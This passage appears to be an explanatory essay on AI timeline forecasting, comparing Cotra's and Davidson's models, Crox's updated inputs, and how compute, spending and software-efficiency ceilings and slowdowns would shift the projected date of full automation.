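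They underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but by Epoch AI's estimates, the cost had already passed that in 2023. They did better than Cotra on algorithms. They expected compute requirements on an image-recognition test to halve every 1.6 years, while she assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years for transformative AI.

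### Davidson's model with newer numbers

Crox put newer data into Davidson's model and moved its date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth was one of two changes Crox made, and by itself it moved the date only to late 2034. Astral Codex Ten attributes the whole shift to faster growth.

The other change cut the requirement for full automation from 10^36 effective FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and Davidson's model assumes a gap of six orders of magnitude between automating 1% and 100% of tasks. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox then made three separate projections. The most aggressive assumes no slowdown and gives 2026. In the other two, growth in compute slows as training costs approach what companies can afford, and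 the later of them gives about 2035. The average of the three is 2030.

The 2.5% estimate is much weaker evidence than the growth data, because it depends on a judgement about what counts as automating a task. Crox's most aggressive scenario had AI automating every task by the end of 2026. That has not happened, since AI agents still can't do open-ended research without people.

The lower requirement also makes the forecast much less sensitive to ceilings. The table uses Crox's starting point of 10^27 effective FLOP at the end of 2024 and growth of 12× a year. It shows when the largest run would reach each requirement if growth continued, and if it slowed at the end of 2029. In the milder slowdown, only spending stops growing, while chips improve 1.49× a year and software 3×. In the severe one, research slows too, and effective compute grows 22% a year, as in Davidson's long-run illustration.

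| Requirement | No slowdown | Spending stops growing | Research slows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 2033 | 2035 | about 2067 |

If Crox's lower estimate of the requirement is right, full automation comes just before a slowdown around 2030, and the ceilings don't affect its date. If the requirement were ten times higher than that, it would be met after the slowdown began, and the severe version of the slowdown would delay full automation by nearly nine years. Under Davidson's original requirement, the slowdown could delay full automation by two years or by more than three decades, depending on its severity.

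Crox also lists physical obstacles much closer than the caps in Cotra's and Davidson's models. Energy might start to limit training runs at about 10^29 physical FLOP, chip production and data at about 10^30, and communication within data centres at about 10^31. Even if energy kept runs from growing past 10^29 FLOP, software 2,000 times as efficient as in 2022 would bring effective compute to 2 × 10^32. Software efficiency would take about seven years to improve that much if it tripled every year.

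### Why the ceilings remain untested

All the caps are still far off, so the years since 2020 have tested only the forecasts' growth rates. At 49% a year, FLOP per dollar rises about sevenfold in five years, while Cotra allowed for a millionfold rise. Her cap on spending for a single training run would now be about $318 billion. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 was about 6% of that.

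Gradual damping would also have been almost impossible to detect. If software was improving 3× a year in 2020 and its ceiling was 12 orders of magnitude away, logarithmic damping would have slowed growth only to about 2.5× a year by 2025. Published estimates of software progress differ by far more than the gap between those two rates.

Faster growth also means reaching the ceilings sooner. At the 1.3× a year that the early forecasts assumed, software would need about 105 years to gain 12 orders of magnitude. At 3× a year it would need 25. Underestimating growth therefore made the forecast dates too late and also made the limits seem further away than they were. This hardly matters if the requirement for AGI is low, because AI will meet it before reaching the limits. If the requirement is high, the slowdown could begin decades earlier than Cotra's model implied, while AGI is still some way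 off.

Forecasts of when growth would begin to slow are easier to test than ceilings, and so far those slowdowns have not appeared. Cotra expected spending on training to rise rapidly until 2025 and then double only every two to two and a half years. In late 2026, compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI was still growing three- to fourfold a year. One developer of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* thought in December 2025 that benchmark progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Within the first year, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Neither result is strong evidence of where growth will end.

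### How far the caps were guesses

Critics have objected that these forecasts rest on guesses, which is largely true of the caps. Davidson describes his investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The simplified forecast's limits of $1 billion and $100 billion are round numbers, and the lower one already looks too low, since a training run would reach it with about a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those nine months.

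Cotra based her 1% cap on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. AI investment is already a larger share of US output than that project was, but the cap may still be about right for a single training run, since developers also need compute to run experiments and serve customers.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism of Cotra's model before its forecasts could be checked. He objected that she used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when a range would have shown how uncertain the dates were. The same criticism applies to her caps on spending and FLOP per dollar.

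The effect of misjudging a spending cap depends on how much compute a capability needs. If training costs grow 3.5× a year, a cap set ten times too low ends rapid growth less than two years too early. The forecast date doesn't change for a capability that needs less compute than the lower cap allows. For one that needs more, the forecast can be decades too late, because spending at the cap grows only as fast as the economy, which takes 78 years to expand tenfold at 3% a year. Better chips and algorithms would shorten that wait, but only while they were still far from their own limits.
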